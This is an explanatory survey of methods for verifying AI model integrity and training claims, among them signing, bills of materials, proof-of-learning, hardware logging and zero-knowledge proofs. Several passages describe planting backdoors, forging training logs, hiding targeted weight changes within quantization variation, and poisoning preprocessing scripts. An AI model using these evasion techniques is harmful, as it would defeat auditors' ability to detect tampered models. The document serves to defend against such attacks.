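A receiver can't tell from valid statements alone whether one is missing. The in-toto framework, which began at New York University, addresses this with a layout, a plan that the project's owner signs in advance. The layout lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each, and the files each may take in and produce. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement with the hashes of the files before and after it, and the receiver's software compares these statements with the layout.

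Suppose the layout for version 8 requires the safety team to test the model between fine-tuning and release. The check fails if the test statement is missing, if an engineer from another team signed it, or if the tested model and the released model have different hashes. The layout can also require several signers for one step, such as two build services that must produce the same program.

This gives an auditor some evidence of completeness, which signatures alone do not. But the operator writes the layout and, after a crash, could sign a new one that no longer requires the test. The investigator should therefore insist on a layout that was in a public log before the release.

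### Sigstore

All these signatures need keys, which engineers lose, share and leave behind on old laptops. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces long-lived keys with ones that last for a single signature:

1. The release manager logs in to an account she already has, for instance at Google or GitHub, and the account provider issues a token that confirms her identity.
2. Her computer makes a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
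3. The authority issues a certificate that links the key to her account and lasts about ten minutes.
4. Her computer signs the file, enters the signature and certificate in Sigstore's transparency log, and deletes the secret key.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the resulting file. An envelope holds the signature and an in-toto statement with the hashes, and a bundle holds the envelope and the certificate. The receiver enters the account and identity provider she expects, and her software checks that the certificate matches them. It also checks that the log or a timestamp places the signature within the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. An automated training job can sign under its own identity, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that every training pipeline do this.

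The key's security now depends on the account's security. An attacker who takes over the release manager's account can sign as her, but the false signature will appear in the public log, where her employer can find it if they check.

The service itself can also have faults. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard in December 2026, describes how Sigstore accepted a defective public key for which one fixed signature is valid for every file. An attacker with a single stolen token could obtain a certificate for this key and a timestamp for the signature within the ten minutes, then use both indefinitely for any file. Chainguard reported the fault on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. An earlier advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-fcv2-xgw5-pqxf* (2026), concerned an older version of the software that receivers run. If that software fetched its list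 of trusted keys from a malicious server, the server could overwrite files on the receiver's computer.

### Signing a model as one unit

A model usually consists of several files. The weights may fill dozens, and others hold settings or, in a language model, the rules for splitting text into the units the model processes. If the operator signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights of version 8 with the settings of version 7, and every signature would still be valid.

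*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains a format for signing models published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's directory, lists the hashes and signs the list. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. The receiver's tool verifies the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the list. Any mismatch makes the check fail. Signers can use Sigstore, company certificates or plain keys. Whichever they use, the receiver has to know in advance whose signature to expect, because a stranger can produce a valid signature on a doctored model.

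CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter it in between. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models.

### Bills of materials

OpenSSF Model Signing identifies a model's exact files but doesn't show what went into making them. Manufacturers have long used bills of materials, which list a product's components, and software companies now use them too. An AI bill of materials adds the base model, the training data and the software used in training. CycloneDX, a standard format for such lists, has a version for machine learning called ML-BOM. For version 8, the list would include version 7, the new city's recordings and the training program. If the recordings later turn out to have faulty labels, the operator can search its lists for every model that used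 them.

Developers currently publish little about how their models were made. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, and found that 29.6 per cent named a base model and 7.1 per cent named training datasets. The dataset figure is better evidence of missing information, because all models have training data but some have no base model. These entries are voluntary tags and much simpler than a full bill of materials.

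A receiver cannot identify a model's training data from its weights, so if the operator leaves an embarrassing dataset out of a signed bill of materials, the receiver cannot tell that list from a complete one.

### Atlas: recording a model's whole life

A record of how a model was made is less likely to leave things out if software writes it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype from Intel that writes such records for every stage from data preparation to deployment. A program runs alongside the training software and hashes every dataset, model and settings file that goes into a step, and every file that comes out. It also records how the weights and settings change during the step. When the step ends, the program signs a statement containing all of this and sends it to a transparency log based on Sigstore's.

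Each statement also includes the hashes of the statements for its inputs, so an auditor can work back from the released model to the raw data. The checking software first compares signatures and file hashes with the expected ones. It then checks that the step ran on the expected software, using a report from hardware that shields the step from the company running the servers. Finally, it follows the chain of statements back as far as the auditor's rules require.

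The researchers tested Atlas on two small jobs, fine-tuning the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8 per cent longer with Atlas. Reusing earlier check results for unchanged files cut checking time by up to half. These measurements are preliminary, and Atlas did not yet fully support the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train large models, so the overhead for a large model could be quite different.

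Atlas assumes that the log's operator and the checkers are honest and that the expected hashes are correct. It also cannot record work on computers where it isn't installed. If an engineer fine-tuned version 8 again on a private machine, the altered weights would enter the next step with no record of the change. An auditor who requires an unbroken chain would notice the gap, but the records wouldn't show what the engineer had done. To confirm that the recorded training produced these weights, somebody would have to repeat at least part of it.

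### Quantized models

People often run a different model file from the one the developer signed. For example, an operator might quantize a model to fit a robot's limited memory, storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. The smaller file has a different hash, so the original signature is not valid for it. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that every fine-tuning or quantization requires a new signature.

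A new signature on a converted copy of a model shows only who made the copy. Someone who tampers with the weights during the conversion can also sign the result. On public sites, the person who quantizes a model is usually not its developer. To establish that a copy is faithful, a checker has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes, as with a reproducible build.

Liu and Tsai investigated whether anyone could do that. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded collections on Hugging Face of files in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded the environment in which the publisher had made the files (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings). The format has no field for this information. In 148 cases, a checker lacked only this information, since the original weights and any other data used in the conversion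 were available.

These details matter because they can change the result of quantization. The software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a short code for each weight and a shared scale for each block. Each weight is roughly the scale times its code, so with a scale of 0.02, code 7 stands for 0.14. The software tries various scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. When two scales are almost equally good, this tiny difference can change which one the software keeps. Two computers can then write different codes for the same model, and the files will have unrelated hashes even though both conversions were done honestly.

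Liu and Tsai next tried to reproduce eight files from four of the collections. They reproduced one using only the information on the publisher's model pages. The pages omitted the rounding setting and did not mention that the publisher had stored some parts of the models at higher precision than the files' labels suggested. With both details, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on a standard PC processor and five on an ARM processor. The remaining file came from an older release of the conversion software whose output depends more on the processor, and they could not reproduce it with any of the six set-ups they tried.

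Many publishers also measure how much each weight matters on a sample text, and use these measurements to choose better scales. When Liu and Tsai repeated the measurements for one model with the same text, none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly, and using the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays of weights. The publisher therefore has to release the measurements, not just the sample text.

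When honestly made copies of a file differ, a mismatch does not prove tampering, and a forger can hide changes among the ordinary differences. Liu and Tsai tested statistical checks on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that about two million small, random changes could pass as ordinary variation. A targeted change that made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" also passed all their checks.

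Turning off the combined operation solves the rounding problem. In one test, this made the output identical on both types of processor for all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality, but it was still not the default in September 2026. Liu and Tsai also propose that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of everything that went into the conversion. Independent checkers would repeat the conversion and post signed results in a transparency log, so ordinary users would not need to repeat it themselves. Checking a random sample of blocks is a poor substitute for repeating the whole conversion. By Liu and Tsai's formula, if a forger has altered ten blocks out of a million, a checker has to recompute about 259,000 blocks for a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one.

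Repeating the conversion also cannot expose a model that a developer has prepared to behave well at full precision and badly after quantization, because a correct conversion will reproduce the bad behaviour. The safety team should therefore test the quantized version 8 as well as the original. The operator should log the hashes of both, because the quantized file is the one an investigator will find on the robot.

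### Files that the signature leaves out

Signing only the weights leaves other ways to change a model's behaviour. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied the scripts and settings files that come with a model to prepare its input and process its output. In fifteen systems built on language and vision-language models, they showed that altering these files could change what users saw without changing the weights. They also split the alteration between a script and a settings file, so that scanning either file alone was unlikely to reveal it.

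If the delivery robot's operator had signed only the weights of version 8, an engineer could have raised the speed level in the settings file and the signature check would still have passed.

The solution is to sign the whole bundle, including scripts and settings, which the OpenSSF format allows and CoSAI recommends. The receiver should also reject files that aren't on the signed list, or an attacker could add a script. Arif and colleagues also propose a filter that checks the script while the system is running and records what it did. Settings that the operator sends to the robot after installation are not in the bundle, so they need their own signed records.

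### Who signs and who checks

Some large companies now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 language models on Hugging Face. Google was working on a signing prototype for its model-sharing site Kaggle, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF format. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face accepted signed commits but had no stated policy on signing.

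Signature checking has not kept up with signing. Many companies run their models with KServe, open-source software that starts more copies of a model when demand rises. In the usual set-up, each new copy downloads the weights from online storage and loads them without verifying them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, writes that enforcing signatures at this point "remains manual". An add-on from the Sigstore project can enforce them, but only where administrators have set it up. Even NVIDIA's own software for running models automatically verifies only checksums, and NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step for the customer. Checksums reliably catch a damaged download but don't show who published the file.

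Slow hashing is no longer much of a reason to skip verifying large models. Spoczynski and Melara note that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. Kliukovkin found that hashing the data during the download avoids almost all of this delay. In his test, downloading 140 gigabytes took 37 minutes. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to that time, while hashing afterwards added about 20 minutes. Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes on the GPU and verified models up to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor, which makes it practical to check a model each time it is loaded.

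Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe check signatures itself and refuse to start a model whose signature is wrong or missing, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. The check also has to cover the model's name and version. Otherwise the attacker could substitute an old release with a known fault, and it would pass because its signature is genuine.

In this design the check runs once, before the model starts, so it would not detect changes made afterwards by someone with access to the machine. On the delivery robot, a technician could alter the files undetected between Wednesday's installation and Friday's crash, unless the robot repeats the check every time it loads the model.

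## Checking a claimed training run by repeating parts of it

The training service's signed statement for version 8 lists what went into the model, but the list could be false. If the operator paid a cloud company to do the training, the company could have skipped half the recordings to save money. One of its employees could have planted a backdoor, for instance by adding recordings that teach the robot to ignore a particular sign. Or the operator may be hiding that it used footage it had no right to use.

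The most direct test is to train version 8 again from the listed ingredients and compare the weights, but for large models this costs too much to do routinely. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that a government repeating every training run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Whatever the model's size, the new weights would probably differ from the original ones even if everyone had been honest.

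### Why honest repeats give different weights

At each training step, the program runs the model on a small batch of examples, measures the errors and calculates the gradient, which shows how a change in each weight would affect the errors. It then shifts the weights slightly to reduce them. The program also makes random choices, such as the order of the examples. It generates these choices from a number called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them.

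Rounding is harder to reproduce, because a rounded sum can depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split them differently. A tiny difference in one step changes the next gradient, and over thousands of steps the weights of the repeated run move away from those of the original.

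Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured this drift in *Proof-of-Learning*. They trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights, order of examples and settings. The repeat ended up about 96 per cent as far from the original as a separately trained model would. When they restarted from the original's weights before each step, the error was only about 0.1 per cent of the distance between separately trained models. Software settings that remove some of the randomness cut the drift over the whole run from 96 to 57 per cent, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point.

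### Proof-of-learning

A verifier, the party that checks the claim, can therefore repeat short stretches of training even when repeating the whole run would fail. Jia and colleagues built a scheme called proof-of-learning on this:

1. The trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every k steps. It also records the settings, which examples went into each step, and the hashes of those examples.
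2. It encrypts this log for the verifier, signs it and can have it timestamped.
3. The verifier examines the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, a statistical test shows whether they look random. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a proof of its own.
4. The verifier loads a checkpoint W_t, repeats the next k steps with the recorded examples and gets W′_{t+k}. It accepts this segment if d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ, where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the permitted distance.

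The permitted distance has to be larger than the error of any honest repeat and well below the distance between two separately trained models. In the researchers' tests, saving one checkpoint per pass through the data left a large enough gap between these limits. Many developers already save checkpoints that often, so the log needed little extra storage. The test for random starting weights was sensitive enough to flag the small classifier after an average of seven training steps, when the model was barely better than guessing.

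Version 8 started from version 7, so its verifier would need a proof for version 7, and so on back to the first model.

Jia and colleagues designed their method for ownership disputes, in which a thief has the final weights but no record of the training that produced them. Their verifier repeats the segments in which the weights changed most, because invented checkpoints tend to produce large jumps. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training. Within about a year, other researchers had made false logs that passed the checks with less computation, partly by exploiting the permitted distance between recorded and recomputed weights. Audits are also harder than theft cases because, as Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a company under audit knows its model's true history and may be willing to spend more on faking that history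 than it spent on training.

### How many segments to repeat

A trainer that can predict which segments the verifier will repeat needs to do only those honestly. The trainer should therefore commit to all its checkpoints beforehand, for example by publishing the root of a Merkle tree. The verifier then chooses segments using randomness that did not exist when the trainer committed, such as the hash of a later Bitcoin block.

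Suppose that a share f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats k of them. Each draw hits an honest segment with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5 per cent of the segments are false, checking 60 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. That chance is almost the same whether the run has 10,000 segments (60 checks cover 0.6 per cent) or 100,000 (0.06 per cent).

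Small frauds are much harder to catch. If one of 1,000 segments is false, 60 random checks have only a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and a 95 per cent chance requires 950 checks. Spot checks will probably catch a trainer that skips a large part of the work but miss one that plants a backdoor in a single segment.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on small models with at most about 500,000 weights. They simulated a cheat who stopped training early and resubmitted the last genuine checkpoint for every skipped segment. The verifier repeated ten segments.

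| Share of the run invented | Runs that should pass, by the formula | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | none |

For the type of model with the worst result, nearly all the runs that passed did so because the verifier had drawn no false segment. In one other, the verifier drew the segment in which the cheat had stopped, but 35 of its 50 steps were genuine. The result was within the permitted distance, which was loose because this type of model gave different results each time, even on one GPU.

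Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. This was because the verifier first trained its own reference model, which it used to set the permitted distance and to check the trainer's log for unusual statistics. The verifier could detect some kinds of tampering from these statistics, but it could not distinguish invented runs from honest ones.

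Nguyen and colleagues also describe two loopholes in their design. To save disk space, the trainer commits to one pass through the data at a time, learns which of its segments the verifier wants, and deletes the others. Once the verifier has drawn all ten, the trainer can invent the rest of the run without risk. Checking every segment with the same small probability, independently of the others, would keep the trainer from knowing when the checks are over. To prevent a trainer from logging one run and releasing the model from another, the verifier must also confirm that each segment starts from the weights with which the previous one ended, and that the last one ends with the released model.

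### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues looked for a test cheap enough to run on every segment. They used the fact that a model briefly overfits to recent training data. Just after training on an example, it predicts that example better than similar ones it has never seen, and this advantage then fades. They measure it as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d,

where d is an example, W is a checkpoint and loss is the size of the model's error. If the trainer used a recording in segment 12, M for that recording should jump between the checkpoints before and after segment 12.

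The verifier only has to run the model, which takes about a third of the computation of training on the same data. The test needs the equivalent of four samples per segment, each containing 1 per cent of the segment's examples. The total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training. Repeating suspicious segments takes additional computation.

The scheme also fixes the random seed in advance. A trainer that could choose its starting weights freely, or tailor its examples to the weights it had reached, might find a false dataset that leads to the same final model. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the seed from the data:

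s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), r)

Here d₁ to d_a are the training examples, H is a hash function and r is a number the trainer picks, which lets it run the same data more than once. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated order, so the trainer has to choose its data before it knows what the weights will be when each example is used. In fine-tuning, where the starting weights already exist, the seed can still determine the order.

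The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. Then they simulated several frauds.

| Fraud | Result |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | The loss looked normal, but the invented checkpoints failed the overfitting test |
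| Leaving out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's data | The overfitting test told even the smallest omission from honest training |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment | The overfitting test found nothing, but the weights had moved suspiciously far, and repeating the segment exposed the fraud |

Undeclared data are the hardest to find because a verifier cannot test for data it does not know about. Choi and colleagues concede that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so the tests cannot reliably detect a backdoor either. In Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, they found that the overfitting was clearer in larger models and fainter towards the end of training. They offered the tests as a first proposal without a proof of security, and later work has found ways to evade them.

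### Handling differences between chips

Allowing any distance between the trainer's weights and the auditor's gives a forger some room to cheat. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the need for this allowance by making different GPUs produce identical weights. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the network. GPUs disagree only in the last digits, so rounding usually erases the difference. Rounding fails to do so when a value lies close to the midpoint between two rounded numbers. In rounding to whole numbers, for example, a GPU that calculated 2.4999 would get 2, while one that calculated 2.5001 would get 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

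The trainer and the auditor can now compare hashes. Each builds a Merkle tree over its checkpoints, and if the roots match, the audit is over. If the roots differ, the two parties compare the hashes one level down, follow the first branch that differs, and repeat until they reach the bottom. With 1,024 checkpoints, they find the first one they disagree on in ten rounds. A judge then repeats only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one to see who is right. The method is called optimistic because the customer accepts the model unless an auditor objects.

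The method reproduced training exactly for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU, both when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The logs for GPT-2 filled about 20 megabytes per step, or 200 gigabytes for a run of 10,000 steps, although the auditor had to correct only about 20 values in each step. A trainer could log false rounding directions, but this would only let it choose among models trained on the right data with the right settings.

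This method exposes even a single altered segment because the auditor repeats the whole run. However, the auditor needs enough computing power for a second training run, and Srivastava and colleagues had not adapted the method to training spread over many machines, which large models need.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) returns to random checks and tolerated differences, but with a stricter comparison. The model's owner first trains honestly for a short time on several types of GPU and records how much the gradients differ. These differences set a limit for each percentile, so a small average cannot hide a large change to a few weights. After training, the verifiers repeat randomly chosen segments. They calculate the gradients at their own end point and at the trainer's, and reject the segment if any percentile of the difference exceeds its limit.

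The researchers set the limits using nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one from AMD. Their largest model was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights, although most tests on it trained only about 25 million of them. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest steps failed when the training settings stayed the same. No simulated fraud succeeded. One simulated attacker knew the limits and kept within them, but could not change the model's behaviour as intended. The same attacker got past proof-of-learning and the overfitting test in at least one setting each. The random audit increased the amount of computation by 14.3 per cent.

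OVIG still misses a fraud in a segment that nobody repeats, so it requires a deposit that the trainer loses if a check fails. In simplified notation, the deposit L deters cheating if

L > (S + (1 − p)V) / (p − e) − R,

where R is the trainer's fee, S is what it saves by cheating, V is what a successful fraud is worth to it, p is the chance of detection and e is the chance of rejecting honest work. Suppose the trainer earns $100,000 for version 8, and somebody offers it another $100,000 to plant a backdoor in one segment of 1,000. Sixty checks give a p of 6 per cent. If e is 0.5 per cent and cheating saves nothing, the deposit has to exceed about $1.6 million, which few contractors would put up for a job of this size.

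### Chips that log their own training

All these checks start from a log that the trainer provides, so they cannot reveal a training run that the trainer leaves out. Shavit proposed a way for governments to detect large undeclared runs using the specialised chips that perform them. At random times, each chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and save a hash of the copy. The times have to be random, or the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

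Inspectors would later pick chips at random and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce the matching weights and a training log that leads to them. The inspectors could check the log by repeating segments of the training. They would also examine the chip for signs of tampering, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, but usually not without leaving physical damage.

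The number of inspections follows from the sampling formula. Training on the scale of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, would occupy about 990 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for a month. Suppose the owner has 100,000 such chips and each saves a hash every ten days on average. About 95 per cent of the chips involved will then have saved at least one during the month, so 0.94 per cent of all the owner's chips carry evidence. To find one of them with a probability of 90 per cent, inspectors have to examine

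log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.0094) ≈ 245 chips a month.

This requires a register of who owns which chips, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates logging on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away. Shavit also left open how to prove that a training log is the only plausible one for a given hash. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends the idea of repeating declared work from training to everyday model use, and would require any model in large-scale use to have a declared training history.

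The plan excludes small jobs to avoid policing people's own computers. Fine-tuning a delivery robot's navigation model would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

### Confidential data and data that do not exist yet

A verifier needs the weights and the training data to repeat a segment. Jia and colleagues let the trainer publish only hashes of its data and reveal the examples that the verifier asks for. The verifier can still see most of the data if training passes over it many times. A verifier that repeats a random 1 per cent of each of 200 passes will see 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, of the examples. A robot's recordings show passers-by as well as trade secrets, so the operator may have legal reasons to refuse to reveal them. OVIG does not keep data secret in a dispute.

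Shavit proposes running the check on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. The operator first hands over hashes of the data, then loads the data itself onto these computers, and only the verdict leaves them. Hardware that both sides trust may be hard to find, and it must also be able to reproduce the original training. If the verifier cannot afford such hardware, Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer itself repeat a chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together, until the stretches between them are short enough for the verifier to check. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both repeating the training and disclosing the data, and trusted hardware can report on the training as it happens, but each method has drawbacks.

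Choi and colleagues compute the seed by hashing data that exist before training starts. If new recordings arrive in large batches, the trainer can compute a new seed for each batch. This does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because the model's own actions produce the next data and there is nothing to hash in advance. Shavit had no solution for this case either.

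The trainer can still save everything the model experienced, and the verifier can use that record to repeat the weight updates. This would check the calculation but not whether the experiences were genuine. The verifier could check practice in a simulator by running the simulator again from its saved seed, but for practice on a real pavement it would have to rely on the robot's own sensor logs.

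## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor confirm that a computation's result is correct without repeating the computation or learning anything else about the weights and data behind it. The operator publishes commitments to the weights and data, then proves that the result follows from the committed values.

A proof about version 8 of the delivery robot's model might cover one decision, such as entering a crossing after receiving a particular camera image, or a score on a safety test. The proof closest to an audit of the change would show that the operator made the new weights by training version 7 on the declared recordings.

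Allen and colleagues note that the cryptocurrency industry often uses "ZK" for proofs that are short but do not necessarily hide the prover's private data. An operator with valuable weights should therefore check that a proof described as "ZK" would keep them secret.

### Proving one multiplication

Suppose the network multiplies a weight, w = 3, by a value from the previous layer, x = 4, and gets y = 12. The operator wants to prove that y = w·x without revealing any of these numbers.

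1. It writes the computation as an equation over a finite field, a set of numbers that wrap round at a prime as hours do on a clock. With the prime 101, the number 200 becomes 99.
2. It picks two random numbers, a = 10 and b = 20, to hide w and x. It also computes c = w·b + x·a = 100 and d = a·b = 200, which becomes 99. Then it commits to all seven numbers.
3. The auditor picks a random number from 1 to 100, say t = 7. The operator reveals w + a·t, x + b·t and y + c·t + d·t², which come to 73, 43 and 8 after wrapping round.
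4. The auditor multiplies 73 by 43 and gets 3,139, which wraps round to 8 and so equals the third number. She also checks that the three revealed numbers fit the commitments, which she can do without opening the commitments one by one if they are of a type that can be added together.

The check works because (w + a·t)(x + b·t) multiplies out to w·x + (w·b + x·a)·t + a·b·t². If y were not w·x, the two sides would be different quadratics, which agree for at most two values of t, so a false y would pass at most 2 times in 100. Real systems often use primes of about 77 digits, which makes the chance negligible. The auditor learns nothing about w and x from the revealed numbers, because a and b are random.

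In practice, software computes t by hashing the commitments, so the operator cannot know t until it has committed. Anyone can check the proof years later without the operator's help.

A network performs billions of multiplications, and proving each one separately would make the proof enormous. A method called sumcheck avoids this by splitting a long sum of products into two halves and using a random number to merge them into a new sum with half as many terms. Repeating this for 24 rounds reduces a claim about 16.8 million products to a claim about a few values, which the operator opens against its commitments. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method layer by layer, from the network's output back to its input.

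### Rounding and non-linear functions

Multiplication and addition are easy to prove, but handling fractions takes more work. A finite field has no fractions, so the software has to scale fractional values up to whole numbers. At a scale of 100, 0.37 × 0.52 becomes 37 × 52 = 1,924, which the software must reduce to 19 to return to the original scale. An ordinary chip does this with very little computation, but in a proof the operator has to commit to the remainder, 24, and show that it lies between 0 and 99.

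Neural networks also use exponentials, square roots and other functions that additions and multiplications cannot express exactly. Most systems handle these with a public table of inputs and outputs, and prove that every input-output pair the network used appears in the table. The tables in Wang (2026), *NanoZK*, have 65,536 entries each and changed the quality of three language models' predictions by less than 0.01 per cent. The auditor must compute the tables herself, because an operator who chose them could control what the network does.

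These functions take up most of the proving time. In Liang and colleagues' tests on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, softmax, a function built on exponentials, took 56 to 64 per cent of it. The main matrix multiplications, which account for most of the computation in ordinary use, took only 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59.

Rounding also means that the proof applies to a slightly different model. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary and provable versions of reward models, which score the answers of other AI models. In tests on 200 pairs of answers per model, the two versions scored the same answer higher in 93.5 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the length of the text. If a robot's two versions differed that often, a proof about one would be poor evidence of what the other did at a crossing. The operator should therefore run the provable version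 on the street.

### Proving a test score

Outsiders usually have to take a developer's test results on trust. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) proposes that the developer commit to the weights, run the model on a public test set and prove every output. Anyone can then check the proofs and the resulting score, while the weights stay secret. The paper demonstrates the method on a range of real-world models, measuring both accuracy and fairness.

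If the test set is public, the operator can train on it beforehand, and the proof will correctly confirm the inflated score. Liang and colleagues prevent this by fixing the order of events. The auditor first states what she will measure and which scores are acceptable, the operator then commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test examples last. Although the "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for proof of training, the method proves nothing about how the operator trained the model. This keeps the amount of computation low, because it does not grow with the number of training steps.

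The same method can compare the new and old models on identical examples. The auditor should include examples of the work the model did before the change. Liang and colleagues cite results in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its error on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. Version 8 could have learned the new city's crossings and become worse at the old ones. The auditor will need new examples for version 9, since the operator has now seen these.

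### Proving that version 8 came from version 7

A proof of training establishes a stronger claim. *ZKBoost* (2026), which presents a system for decision-tree models, defines such proofs so that anyone who produces a valid one must know a dataset that matches the commitment and yields the committed model under the stated procedure. Training is much harder to prove than inference (running a finished model) because the proof must also cover the gradients and weight updates of thousands of steps.

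*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that works in two parts. The trainer first proves that it trained the hidden weights on the hidden dataset. The auditor can then ask a question about either, such as how many recordings came from a certain district, and the trainer proves that its answer is correct. Both parts include a hash of the weights, so the trainer cannot answer for a different model. ZkAudit does reveal the model's architecture (the number and type of its layers).

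Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, address the case closest to the robot operator's. Before training, the operator would publish the hash of version 7, a commitment to the recordings, and the hash of a plan that lists settings such as the size of each weight update. It then proves for every step that the examples came from the committed recordings and that the update followed the plan. Each proof also contains the hash of the weights before the step and the hash after it, which gives a chain:

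h₀ → h₁ → h₂ → … → h_T

h₀ belongs to version 7 and h_T to version 8. Because the links have to match, the operator cannot skip a step or insert weights from another run. Software then merges the step proofs into a single short proof. The auditor checks this proof and compares h₀ and h_T with the release records of the two versions.

The proof can also enforce limits on the data. In one simulated audit, the rules allowed at most 5 per cent medical examples, and the auditor could confirm that the limit was met without seeing any of the examples. When the researchers deliberately changed the training settings partway through, the proofs failed.

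The method reduces computation by using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA at a typical setting (rank 8) trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An operator that retrains the whole network could not reduce computation this way.

The reported results call for some caution. Akgül and colleagues do not name the language model they used, so readers can infer little from the reported times about the effect of model size. They also report a merged proof for a pass of 10,000 steps, although one pass over their main dataset of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, takes only 3,125. The proof also allows small numerical deviations at each step. The researchers concede that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee, and forgers exploited loose tolerances to get past proof-of-learning.

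### What the proofs cost

The table adds three systems to those above. Kaizen, published by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024, produces proofs of neural network training. zkLLM (2024) and zkGPT (2025) produce proofs of language model inference. The figures for Kaizen and ZkAudit come from Liang and colleagues, who do not specify the hardware. Most of the figures for zkLLM and zkGPT come from Wang. Text lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

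| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hardware for proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 s | 9 KB | 6 ms | – |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 s | 1.6 MB | 130 ms | – |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A fine-tuning run | Not named | 17–31 s per step | 4.1 MB for the run | 181 ms for the run | 2–4 GPUs |
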